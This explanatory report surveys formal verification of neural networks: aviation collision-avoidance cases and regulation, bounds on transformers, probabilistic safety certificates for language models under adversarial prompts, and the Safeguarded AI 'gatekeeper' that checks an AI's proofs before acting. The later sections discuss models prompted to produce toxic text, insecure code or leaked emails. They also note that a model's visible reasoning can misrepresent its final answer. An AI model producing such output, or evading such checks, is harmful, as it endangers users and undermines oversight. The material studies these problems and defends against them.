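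The network is small, with eight inputs, two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs and one output, which sets a turn of up to 3 degrees per second to either side. Even so, the team had to adapt the problem to the tool, Marabou. The output passes through a smooth function called tanh, which Marabou couldn't process, so the team removed it and converted the limits on the output accordingly. This loses nothing because tanh always rises. One input also depends on two others through a sine, and Marabou accepts only linear constraints, so the team fixed one of the angles in each analysis. The results therefore cover only the values they chose.

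The aircraft is supposed to stay at least 2,000 metres from the intruder. Proving this for a whole flight would require a closed-loop analysis, so the team checked a single moment: whether the network can choose a turn that brings the aircraft closer when they are exactly 2,000 metres apart.

Suppose the intruder is to the right and both aircraft fly at the same speed. The distance shrinks if, after the turn, the aircraft points further to the right than the intruder does. For example, if the intruder's heading is 2 degrees further right, a right turn of 3 degrees shrinks the distance but a turn of 1 degree does not. The network can turn the aircraft by at most 3 degrees in a second, so the turn it picks affects whether the distance shrinks only when the two headings differ by less than that. In those cases the condition is a simple comparison between an output and an input, which Marabou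 can check.

The team tested a range of intruder directions, from straight ahead to straight behind, and found violations for every one. In each case, the network could have kept the aircraft far enough from the intruder but didn't.

The network met expectations in only one of six tested situations where a pilot would know what to do. When the two aircraft were close together and flying in the same direction, it always turned away. It failed in the others, which included a head-on approach, an intruder overtaking from behind, and an intruder too far away to need a strong turn. In a separate test of local robustness, a change of 0.02 in the scaled inputs was enough to change the network's output from a strong left turn to a right turn.

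The violations at 2,000 metres are less alarming than they sound. The aircraft fly at no more than 70 metres per second and their headings differ by at most 6 degrees after the turn, so they approach each other at no more than about 7 metres per second and could not meet for more than four minutes. The study also didn't establish whether the aircraft would ever reach these positions in flight. The failures in the head-on situation are more serious because the aircraft close quickly.

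The likely cause is that the simulator rarely produced such situations during training. Liu, Cofer and Osipychev suggest training the network further on the counterexamples, which would make the verifier useful even without a final proof, but don't report doing so. In a related demonstration, Collins instead added a run-time monitor that can switch from the network's plan to a backup.

### What the rules ask for

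EASA published the current version of its machine learning guidance in March 2024. It covers systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. Applicants must show that a network performs well, copes with disturbances and generalises to new data, but they may choose their methods, so formal proof is permitted but not required. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA is exploring formal methods as an acceptable way to meet the guidance's objectives.

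EASA will initially accept machine learning only where no learned component needs level A or B, the most critical levels, and only for networks that learn from labelled examples before they enter service. A developer who converts a network to run on aircraft hardware must also show that the conversion doesn't degrade the network's behaviour. This requirement matters for proofs because of the rounding errors described earlier.

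The planned international standard is ARP6983, which the European standards body EUROCAE calls ED-324. EUROCAE and its American counterpart, SAE International, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it. The first SAE ballot did not end until April 2025, and it left the committee about 1,800 comments to address, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more comments from 1 August to mid-September. The committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026.

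The standard missed that date. In October 2026, the working group's EUROCAE page, *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A companion document with worked examples is due in June 2027.

The first edition of the standard will cover only level C and below, and only networks that don't learn in service. The committee's presentation describes requirements for data, training and verification but doesn't mention formal proof. Ducoffe presents formal methods as one way for a developer to meet the standard. The final text could differ, but neither account suggests that it will require proofs.

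ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, sets out a methodology for using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them.

The FAA has no general rules for machine learning yet and decides case by case. The first case was a Collins network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins chose it as a trial because it was level D and the pilot always makes the decision. The company described the network, its operating conditions, the data and the training to the FAA, and submitted test results. They then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the regulations, and the FAA approved a document recording the agreement. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, list no formal proof among the evidence.

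The Collins case is perhaps the most informative in aviation. Collins knew how to verify networks and had just completed a project on the subject with EASA, yet test results were enough when it introduced a compact network to a regulator for the first time.

The FAA is also funding research on more critical uses. Its *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) concerns a component at the highest design assurance level, but it is a research report, not a product approval.

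### Products, pilot projects and demonstrations

A proof supports a product's release if the developer or regulator relied on it when deciding to put the product into service. None of the cases named below meets that test. The table separates networks that are close to use from research projects and published demonstrations.

| Industry | Network | How far it got | Part that formal verification played |
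|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Collins altitude adviser | FAA agreed how to certify it | none reported |
| Aviation | Boeing collision avoidance | controlled flight experiment | found unwanted behaviour |
| Aviation | Collins bearing life | pilot project with EASA | proofs and counterexamples, mostly local |
| Aviation | Airbus braking distance | company research | methods explained on a toy network |
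| Cars | Changan image segmentation | competition benchmark | test problem for verifiers |
| Energy | power-grid planning | competition benchmark | test problem for verifiers |
| Medicine | healthcare examples in MLEAP | research project | test of robustness methods |

The car example comes from the Chinese manufacturer Chongqing Changan Automobile. Its engineers argued that verification research concentrated too much on image classification, when self-driving cars also need to know which parts of an image belong to which object. They contributed two simplified networks that separate a car from its background in pictures of 47 by 31 pixels. Each specification requires the network to label about 90% of the pixels correctly when every value may change by 1/255 or 3/255. The engineers selected images on which the networks already got nearly 99% right. This shows that at least one car manufacturer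 was interested in verification in 2022, but not that the company has used verification on a car.

There is less evidence for other industries. In a presentation published by EASA, Numalis lists railways, health and defence among its markets but names no customer's product. The company also says there that it has 23 people and edits an ISO/IEC standard on AI robustness. The studies discussed here contain no example from finance, but most of them are about aviation, so this is weak evidence about whether banks use formal verification.

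Companies could easily have used proofs without leaving a public record, because they rarely publish their certification evidence. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) reports that the French tool has been used in multiple collaborations with industrial partners, and some of that work may have had an undisclosed influence on a product. EASA expected to grant its first formal approvals for machine learning by the end of 2025, and an applicant could have included unpublished proofs in its evidence.

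In these cases, companies tried verifiers on realistic networks, and the tools found real faults. The cases don't show how many products depend on a proof. The number is probably small, because a company that had gained an approval this way would have good reason to advertise it, and Collins and Boeing published even their unfinished work.

### Why practitioners hold back

Engineers and regulators most often cite network size as the obstacle. After the ForMuLA project, EASA named it as the main challenge, and Cofer writes that complex networks can't yet meet the objectives for critical components. He sees vision as the hardest case, partly because the networks are huge and partly because their requirements are hard to write down.

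Another complaint concerns the tools. Belkacem and colleagues found in 2024 that most were academic, with only a few industrial products starting to appear. Liu, Cofer and Osipychev had to rework even a 128-neuron network before Marabou could read it. The tools are becoming more accessible. Since 2026 MATLAB, which many engineers already use, has offered α,β-CROWN as an add-on, and MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows how to use it on the ACAS Xu networks. Engineers still have to decide which properties to prove and persuade regulators to accept the results.

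Developers also have simpler ways to gain confidence in many of the networks that a verifier can handle. Cofer gives two examples for systems with few inputs. A developer can round every input to a point in the training data, so the network only receives values it was trained on, or test the whole range of inputs at high resolution. Covering three inputs at a hundred steps each takes a million tests, which a computer can run quickly, but ten inputs would take 10<sup>20</sup>, which makes a proof much more attractive.

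Cofer's map of aviation uses suggests a more basic reason for the slow uptake. At level D, he proposes testing the network as a black box against its requirements, which requires no proof. Vision systems need stronger evidence, but they are too complex to verify. Simple networks in critical roles fall between these two cases. He thinks they could be approved up to level A, with formal methods as one way to justify approval. Proofs would be most valuable for these networks, but EASA does not yet accept learned components at levels A and B, and the first edition of ARP6983 excludes them.

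Companies also have less need for a network in this middle group. Cofer points out that the simple applications have existing alternatives, and that engineers choose a network mainly to save memory or computing time. The ACAS Xu lookup table, for example, already worked, and its only problem was its size. If certifying the network costs more than a larger memory chip, the company can keep the table.

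## Language models: what can be proved about a transformer

The networks that aviation companies verified had few inputs, and engineers could write down their requirements. Language models have neither advantage, and their design is harder to analyse.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. It passes these lists through a stack of layers and returns a probability for every possible next token. To write a response, the computer picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Almost all language models are transformers, a design that combines ordinary layers of neurons with an operation called attention.

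### Why attention is hard to bound

Attention lets each token draw information from the others. For every token, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one token's query by another token's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the token receives the average of the values under those weights. If Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens and d is the length of a key, the result is

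softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V

A ReLU layer only ever multiplies an uncertain value by a fixed weight, so everything except the ReLU itself is linear. In attention, both factors depend on the input. Suppose one entry of a query, q, and one entry of a key, k, can each lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Two flat planes then lie above their product everywhere:

- qk ≤ 1 + q − k
- qk ≤ 1 − q + k

At q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1. The first formula gives 3, which is useless, and the second gives exactly −1. At q = −1 and k = 1, the first gives −1 and the second gives 3. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020), on which most later methods build, always used the same plane. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, mix the two in proportions 1 − α and α, and adjust α separately for each product. They found that the smaller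 of two planes can be written with a ReLU, so the method α,β-CROWN uses to adjust its slopes also works here.

No choice of α eliminates the error. Queries and keys come from the same text, so q and k may rise and fall together. If both equal x, their product is x², which is never negative. The two planes that bound the product from below are −1 − q − k and −1 + q + k, and at x = 0 every mixture of them gives −1, although the true product is 0.

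Softmax adds another difficulty because the weights it produces always add up to 1. With two tokens whose scores each lie between −1 and 1, each weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88, and a verifier that bounds the weights separately has to allow for both being 0.88 at once. The 2020 method bounds the exponentials in the softmax formula, then their sum, then the quotient, and loses some precision at every step. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) bounds the whole function more tightly, and so certified significantly more inputs. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) gives an exact method, but it applies to transformers with a simpler replacement for softmax, and Liu and colleagues consider it less scalable.

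The network then multiplies these uncertain weights by uncertain values and passes the result to the next layer. Doubling the width of the input ranges doubles the width of the output ranges in a linear layer but can quadruple it in a product, so loose bounds quickly get looser with depth.

### The largest transformers verified

Liu and colleagues tested their method on ten transformers that classify sentences as positive or negative. They let the embedding of one word vary and searched for the largest radius within which they could prove that the classification stays the same. The new method was hardly better than the 2020 one on transformers with one layer, but it proved radii up to 3.6 times as large on those with six. The average time per sentence on one dataset rose from 6 seconds for one layer to 16 minutes for six.

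Judging by the layer sizes that Liu and colleagues give, the six-layer network has roughly 9 million parameters, excluding its embedding table. They also verified TinyBERT, a compact four-layer model that many other researchers have used.

The vision transformers in the annual competition are far smaller, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Their proposers, as Kaulen and colleagues report, reduced the number of layers and attention heads because transformers are so difficult to verify. One network has two layers and splits each photograph into four patches, which it treats as tokens, and the other has three layers and uses 16 patches. They classify about 60% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Even on these small networks, α,β-CROWN left more than a third of the tasks unsolved in 2025.

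The sizes probably differ because the competition fixes the radius at 1/255 and lets all 3,072 values of the photograph vary, while Liu and colleagues change a single word and accept whatever radius they can prove.

Both groups also simplified layer normalisation, in which a transformer divides each token's numbers by a measure of their spread, which is another uncertain quantity. The competition's networks divide by constants fixed in training, and most of Liu and colleagues' networks leave the division out.

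Llama 3.3, an open-weight language model from Meta, has 70 billion parameters. That is about 7,000 times as many as the six-layer sentence classifier and nearly a million times as many as the competition's transformers. Longer inputs add to the problem because the number of attention scores grows with the square of the input's length. Sixteen patches produce 256 scores in each attention head, whereas a prompt of 10,000 tokens produces about 50 million. A language model may also need hundreds of runs to write a response, with a random choice after each, while a classifier needs only one run.

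### No formula for "harmless"

Even a verifier fast enough for Llama would need a property to prove. Image researchers could at least assume that a tiny change to the pixels shouldn't matter. Text has no equivalent, since adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. A radius around a word's embedding is easy to define, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the region may contain few meaningful words.

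In principle, "harmless" could be defined by a set of forbidden responses, but nobody can list them or give a formula for them. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) states that harmfulness has no complete formal specification and that no algorithm can decide in general whether a piece of code is secure.

Researchers instead choose a program, called an oracle, that reads a response and accepts or rejects it. The oracle may look for forbidden words, match patterns in code or run a trained classifier. Any proof is then about the oracle's verdict. In one experiment in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026), the oracle classifies a response to a question about making an explosive as harmful if it contains any of three chemical names. It would therefore reject a refusal that mentions one of them and accept full instructions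 that use only chemical formulas. A trained classifier makes fewer such obvious mistakes, but then the specification is itself an unverified neural network.

Honesty is even harder to specify because it depends on how a statement relates to the information the model has, and an oracle that reads only the response cannot check that.

### Boxes around sentences

The competition's safeNLP benchmark applies verification to text by keeping the problem small. It uses two classifiers that could screen the messages people send to a chatbot. One recognises when users ask whether they are talking to a machine, which EU law requires chatbots to disclose. The other deals with medical questions.

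The proposers built each specification from a sentence that the classifier should recognise:

1. Make variants of the sentence by changing characters and words, and have a language model called Vicuna paraphrase it.
2. Convert all the variants into lists of 30 numbers with Sentence-BERT, a transformer that gives sentences of similar meaning similar numbers.
3. Take the smallest box that contains all of these lists.
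4. Require the classifier to recognise every point in the box.

If each variant were described by two numbers instead of 30, three variants might lie at (0.2, 0.7), (0.3, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.9). The box around them would run from 0.2 to 0.4 for the first number and from 0.5 to 0.9 for the second. A verifier can handle such a box easily because the classifier is small.

A proof covers every variant used to build the box, but so would running the classifier on each one. Unlike those tests, the proof also covers any other sentence whose numbers fall inside the box, though nobody knows which sentences those are. An ordinary paraphrase at (0.45, 0.6) would lie outside the box, and the box may contain sentences with a different meaning, which the classifier ought to reject. Many points in the box probably correspond to no sentence, so a counterexample may not be a real mistake. Cordeiro and colleagues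 use the term "embedding gap" for this mismatch between the objects a programmer cares about and the numbers a verifier works on.

The proof also doesn't cover the transformer that produces the numbers. If Sentence-BERT places a question in the wrong part of the space, the classifier can satisfy its specification and still fail to recognise it. The benchmark covers only whether the chatbot recognises a question, so the chatbot could recognise it and then give a false answer.

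### Proving that a transformer finds the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues avoided the specification problem by choosing a task with an exact right answer. They trained 151 transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. Each has one layer and one attention head, and the reported dimensions imply about 8,300 parameters. On average, the transformers answered 99.92% of all possible inputs correctly.

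The aim was to prove a lower bound on each network's accuracy over all 64<sup>4</sup> (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. Unlike a proof of local robustness, such a bound covers every input the network can receive. Each proof combines a program, which calculates a number from a network's weights, with a theorem that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy. Running the program on a particular network completes the proof, so the amount of arithmetic it does is a fair measure of the proof's length.

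The obvious program computes the exact accuracy by trying every possible input sequence, but its running time grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, and Gross and colleagues could run it on sequences of at most four tokens.

To find shorter proofs, the researchers first worked out what algorithm the networks had learned, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. A number's attention score rises steadily with its size, so each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of the next smaller one. The network then copies the number it gives the most weight. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and removing the parts of the network that represent order left the average accuracy almost unchanged.

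This understanding shortens the proof. The network's answer depends on a weighted average, so if it is right when the largest number appears with each of the others separately, it is also right when they all appear together. The program therefore only needs to check lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last (the position where the network gives its answer) and one other. This takes about four million times less arithmetic. The bound falls to 95.3%, because the program assumes the least favourable order and counts a list as wrong if any of its simpler versions fails.

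Even shorter proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers. For instance, the program can find the most damage any last number could do to the answer and assume it for every possible largest number. Like the interval bounds in the earlier examples, the resulting bound can be too loose, because it combines worst cases that may never occur together.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved (average) |
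|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2<sup>47</sup> | 99.9% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 2<sup>25</sup> | 95.3% |
| Bound parts of the network separately, then combine them carefully | 2<sup>21</sup> | 70.2% |
| Bound the parts separately and simply add the worst cases | 2<sup>21</sup> | 34.9% |
| Also use the cheapest approximation of the attention scores | 2<sup>21</sup> | 31.6% |

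The careful way of combining the parts doubles the bound with about the same amount of computation. It works because Gross and colleagues knew which parts barely change from one input to another. They also found that proofs of the same length gave better bounds for networks whose attention scores fit the simple description more closely.

The parts of the network that Gross and colleagues couldn't explain caused the most trouble. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, each a simple pattern plus a little leftover noise. In the real network the noise stays small. But a proof that approximates each matrix separately has to allow for the noise combining in the worst possible way, which makes the calculated error orders of magnitude too large and the accuracy bound worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such noise doesn't build up. If they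 are right, this is a serious obstacle for language models, where unexplained noise could accumulate over dozens of layers.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) also presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations of how a network works, since a good explanation should give a tight bound from a short proof. It cites further papers on the method from 2024 and 2025. This more modest use could be valuable to interpretability researchers even if nobody ever proves anything about a large model with compact proofs.

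### Certificates from random prompts

For full-size models, researchers settle for weaker guarantees, and statistical ones are the easiest to obtain. *Lumos* (2025) describes the usual procedure. The evaluator defines a probability distribution over prompts, draws N prompts independently, counts the acceptable responses and calculates a confidence interval for their true rate, usually with the Clopper-Pearson method (1934).

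If all n responses are acceptable, the upper limit of the 95% interval for the failure rate is 1 − 0.025<sup>1/n</sup>, or 0.37% for 1,000 prompts. To lower that limit to one in a million, the evaluator would need about 3.7 million prompts without a failure.

This works for a model of any size, including one that outsiders can reach only over the internet. But the certificate applies only to prompts drawn from the stated distribution, and someone trying to misuse a model does not pick prompts at random. The count also depends on whoever judges the responses. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) offers certificates that stay statistically valid when the judge is imperfect, using a set of examples labelled by people. Any bias in those labels carries over to the certificate, and the paper warns against over-reliance on statistical certificates in high-stakes settings without other safeguards.

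*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) adapts randomised smoothing, which certifies image classifiers by adding noise, to attacks that replace some of a prompt's tokens or add a suffix. Each certificate applies to a single prompt and holds with 99% confidence, based on how many of a million random samples a detector flags as harmful. The full set of experiments, on 50 prompts, took about two weeks on eight graphics processors.

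### Adding up the probabilities of responses

Wadhwa and colleagues calculate bounds that hold with certainty, but each bound applies to only one prompt. Suppose a model answers a prompt with "Yes" with probability 0.6 and "No" with probability 0.3, and of these two the oracle accepts only "Yes". The probability of an acceptable answer is then between 0.6 and 0.7, because some or all of the answers that share the remaining 0.1 might also be acceptable.

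Their verifier, BEAVER, does this for longer responses. It starts with an empty response and repeatedly extends the most probable unfinished one by every possible next token. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. When a response is complete, the oracle accepts or rejects it, and BEAVER subtracts its probability from the undecided total. Wadhwa and colleagues proved that no other order of extending responses resolves all those above a given probability in fewer runs of the model.

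BEAVER uses a form of branch and bound that splits responses instead of neurons. It never analyses the weights, so a larger model takes more compute per run but doesn't loosen the bounds. This lets BEAVER handle a model with 70 billion parameters, far more than any conventional verifier can handle.

The 2026 version of the study covers five open-weight models and three kinds of unwanted output. The table shows results for two of these kinds, toxic text and insecure code, with 300 prompts each. A prompt is "risky" if BEAVER proved that the model's probability of giving a response the oracle rejects is above 10%, and "safe" if it proved that this probability is at most 10%. Each prompt combines a request with instructions designed to provoke bad output, so the counts apply to models under attack.

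| Model | Parameters | Toxic text: risky / safe / undecided | Insecure code: risky / safe / undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 billion | 281 / 1 / 18 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14 billion | 262 / 0 / 38 | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 93 / 74 / 133 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

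BEAVER is good at proving that a model is unsafe. In tests for toxic text from Llama, it identified more risky prompts than a method based on random sampling, which found 34 despite running the model more than four times as often.

Proving safety is much harder. A "safe" verdict still allows one response in ten to be bad, which is far too many for most purposes. A stricter threshold would require BEAVER to resolve nearly all of the probability, and it is far from doing so. For Qwen3-4B and toxic text, the average bounds on the probability of an acceptable response were 68.4% and 90.8%, which leaves 22% undecided. These responses were at most 32 tokens long, about a sentence or two, and the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length.

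The results for single prompts can also be combined into a statistical certificate. In the third task, the models could reveal email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public archive of the bankrupt company's messages. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in the distribution make each model reveal an address with more than 10% probability. Anyone who downloads a model could repeat the calculation with prompts similar to their own.

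Wadhwa and colleagues also tested two reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. When the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security check, BEAVER still proved that the final answer was risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other. The test used only ten prompts per task, but it suggests that reading a model's reasoning can be an unreliable way to judge its safety.

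Nazeri and colleagues look for much rarer failures. They average the model's internal activations over 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to a prompt, and use the difference between the two averages as a direction associated with harmful output. The search then favours responses whose activations point that way. If the direction is misleading, the search finds fewer harmful responses, but the bound remains valid because it only adds up the probabilities of those it has found.

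For a question about how to rob a bank, the method proved that one setting of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model gives a harmful response with a probability of at least 0.0000013. Random sampling with the same budget found no harmful response, which showed only that the probability was below 10%, with 95% confidence. The true value could be anywhere between these bounds, so the lower bound alone is a poor guide to how dangerous the model is. Some of the lower bounds are too small to matter. One, for Microsoft's Phi-4, is about 4 × 10<sup>−34</sup>. If the true probability were that low, a model answering a billion prompts per second since the Big Bang would almost certainly never have given a harmful response.

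### A bound for every possible prompt

In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) prove an upper limit on off-topic responses, such as tax advice from a health chatbot. The limit holds for every prompt, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, which none of the methods above can prove.

Their system, VALID, combines the main language model L with a small guide model G, which they train only on text about the permitted topic. The guide never sees the prompt, so no prompt can manipulate it. VALID works as follows:

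1. L writes a response y to the prompt x.
2. G calculates G(y), the probability that it would have written y itself.
3. VALID releases y if L(y|x), the probability that L gave it, is at most 2<sup>kN</sup> times G(y), where N is the number of tokens in y and k is a chosen constant.
4. Otherwise it tries again, and after T failed attempts it declines to answer.

In one attempt, the chance of writing and releasing a particular response y is at most 2<sup>kN</sup>·G(y), because VALID blocks y whenever L(y|x) exceeds this bound. Over T attempts, the chance is at most T times this bound. Suppose an off-topic response has 20 tokens and the guide gives each a probability of 0.01. Then G(y) is 10<sup>−40</sup>, and with k = 3 and T = 1, no prompt can produce this response with a probability above about 10<sup>−22</sup>.

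The limit applies to one exact sequence of words, and the same tax advice can be worded in a great many ways. Ruling out the advice in every wording would require adding up the limits for all of them, which Emde and colleagues consider intractable. They instead report the highest limit for any response in a finite test set. In one experiment, the main model was Gemma 2, with 2 billion parameters, and the guide had 34 million.

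As with randomised smoothing, the guarantee covers only the combined system, so it does not help with models whose weights are public, which anyone can run without the guide. Staying on topic is also only part of being harmless, because dangerous medical advice is on topic for a health chatbot. The approach is still promising for narrow uses where the permitted topic is easy to illustrate with examples and a refusal does little harm.

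### Estimates instead of proofs

If exact bounds are infeasible, an accurate estimate may still be useful. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the probability that a model gives a harmful response. Nazeri and colleagues explain that the method needs fewer samples because it draws them from deliberately unsafe versions of the model, which produce harmful responses more often. The estimate has no proven error bound.

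The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that also funded Gross and colleagues' work on compact proofs, wants to use heuristic arguments to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights, without running it on samples. A proof has to allow for unexplained noise combining in the worst way, but a heuristic argument treats that noise as random unless there is a reason to think otherwise.

If a neuron adds up many small, unrelated contributions, the total roughly follows a bell curve. When that total has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, we can calculate that the neuron's average output after the ReLU is about 0.40, without choosing any inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends such calculations to a whole network. At each layer, the method tracks the neurons' averages, how they vary together, and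 how far their values depart from a bell curve.

The test networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, or about 330,000 weights. For the same amount of computation, the method's estimates were more accurate than sampling, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The advantage was larger for rarer events, which makes the method interesting for safety, since the worst failures of an AI system may be too rare to show up in any sample.

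But all of these networks were untrained, with random weights. Wu and colleagues proved that the error is small on average over many random networks, for a class of neurons that doesn't include ReLUs. The estimate could still be badly wrong for a single network, and training may create the kind of structure that makes it wrong. They hope developers could one day make catastrophic failures much rarer by training models directly on such estimates. So far they have used the estimates to train one small network to imitate another with random weights.

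## The Safeguarded AI programme: proofs around powerful AI

Verifiers can still prove very little about a network with billions of parameters. An alternative is to require a proof about the network's output, such as a plan, a design or a control program, without examining the network itself. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and 15 co-authors proposed this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, published in May 2024. Several had worked on verification for years. Sanjit Seshia co-wrote the 2016 Berkeley agenda, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark argued, also in 2016, that AI designs should be verifiable, and Clark Barrett co-wrote Reluplex.

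A guaranteed safe AI system, in their sense, has these parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world around it
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which supplies a proof, open to inspection, that the AI meets the specification as long as the world behaves like the model

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding document of a British research programme, describes a "gatekeeper" built from these parts. A powerful AI may propose anything, but the gatekeeper carries out a proposal only if it comes with a valid proof.

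### Why the gatekeeper can ignore the network

Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is easy if it spells out every step, as with the multipliers for linear constraints described earlier. Dalrymple wants the AI to search for the proof and a small, formally verified program to check it. Nobody then has to trust the AI, however large it is, because the checker rejects invalid proofs.

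He contrasts this with the usual ways of testing a frontier model. Evaluators try a finite set of prompts, or skilled people try to provoke bad behaviour, and if they find nothing, they still know little about the prompts they didn't try. Dalrymple wanted a limit on the probability of harm that holds for every plausible starting condition. He soon revised his plan to also accept estimates that are only certain to become correct as the computation grows, provided that they include a search for bad cases.

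The programme returns to verifying a neural network for controllers that act many times a second, because they can't wait for a large model to write a proof each time. Dalrymple's plan was to turn the frontier model into a smaller network, trained to be easy to verify, and prove in advance how it would behave. Another option was to run a fast verifier next to the controller and check each action in real time. The first option faces all the limits on learned controllers described earlier, though the network is much smaller than the original.

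### A power grid, step by step

One of the programme's main examples was balancing an electricity grid, which means matching supply to demand without overloading any line. According to ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), balancing Britain's grid cost £7 billion in 2022/3, so even a small improvement would save a lot of money.

Imagine a town that receives its electricity over two parallel lines, A and B, and also has a large battery. Line A can safely carry 200 megawatts. Power divides between the lines according to their impedance, roughly how strongly each one resists the current. Line A has half the impedance of line B, so it carries two thirds of the total. An AI decides how much power the battery supplies this evening. The gatekeeper would work like this:

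1. Engineers and AI assistants write the world model. It contains the rule for how the power divides, the behaviour of the battery and a forecast that demand will stay between 280 and 320 megawatts with a probability of at least 99.99%. People audit the model, because everything afterwards depends on it.
2. The grid operator writes the specification, which is that the probability of line A carrying more than 200 megawatts must be at most 1 in 10,000.
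3. The AI proposes that the battery supply 30 megawatts, and attaches a proof. At the highest forecast demand, the lines have to deliver 320 − 30 = 290 megawatts, and line A carries two thirds of that, or about 193.
4. The checker confirms that every step follows from the world model and that the result meets the specification. The gatekeeper then passes the instruction to the battery.
5. If the AI can't supply a valid proof, a simpler backup controller takes over. The same happens if the meters show a demand above 320 megawatts, because the proof no longer applies. A run-time monitor watches for this.

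If the AI had proposed 10 megawatts, the load on line A could have reached 207, so no valid proof would have existed. The gatekeeper would have blocked the plan whether the AI had made a mistake or was trying to cause a blackout.

Dalrymple also suggests a subtler specification, which limits only the harm that would not have happened if the AI had done nothing. Suppose the AI charges the battery at 20 megawatts while the town uses 290. Line A then carries 207 megawatts instead of 193, so the AI has caused an overload. If the town uses 310, line A is overloaded even with the battery idle, so the overload does not count against the AI, although charging makes it worse. This specification stops a controller from doing damage, but an operator who wants to prevent blackouts also needs the absolute limit.

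Real grids have far more lines, and alternating current obeys non-linear equations. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) describes a controller that resembles a gatekeeper and tests it on simulated grids of up to 118 junctions. Before the controller acts, a safety layer simulates the action's short-term effects. It rejects any action that would overload a line or cut off part of the grid. Running a simulation is much easier than writing a proof, but it covers only the conditions simulated, while the proof above covers every demand in the forecast range.

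### What if the model is wrong?

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs are about symbols rather than the physical world. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that the onboard software was free of certain kinds of internal bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

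Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, similarly argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model moves the problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the effort asking directly what could go wrong.

*Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids* (2026) explains that old equipment and incomplete records leave operators unsure of the impedance of their local lines. Suppose that in the grid example, line A's impedance is really 10% lower than recorded and line B's 10% higher. Line A then carries 71% of the power instead of 67%. With the battery at 30 megawatts, line A may have to carry 206 megawatts, which overloads it even though every step of the proof was correct.

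Steve Omohundro, who with Tegmark had proposed mathematical proof as the only path to controllable AI, answered Dickson in the discussion under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that physicists already have a complete theory of everyday matter and that each branch of engineering has its own well-tested models and rules for safe design. He added that people can design new systems to be verifiable and don't have to verify existing ones.

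Other readers doubted that fundamental physics helps much. One wrote that nobody could use quantum theory alone to work out in detail how water freezes under pressure. Engineers use approximations that suit a particular problem, fill the gaps with measurements and add generous margins.

Omohundro doesn't need quantum theory for a grid, though, because the equations for power lines are reliable and engineers can put their uncertainty about the impedances into the model. Dalrymple planned for this. He wanted a modelling language that could handle both unknowns with a probability, such as demand, and unknowns with only a range, such as a badly documented impedance. If both impedances may be off by 10%, the battery must supply at least about 38 megawatts instead of 20, but the proof then covers the real line.

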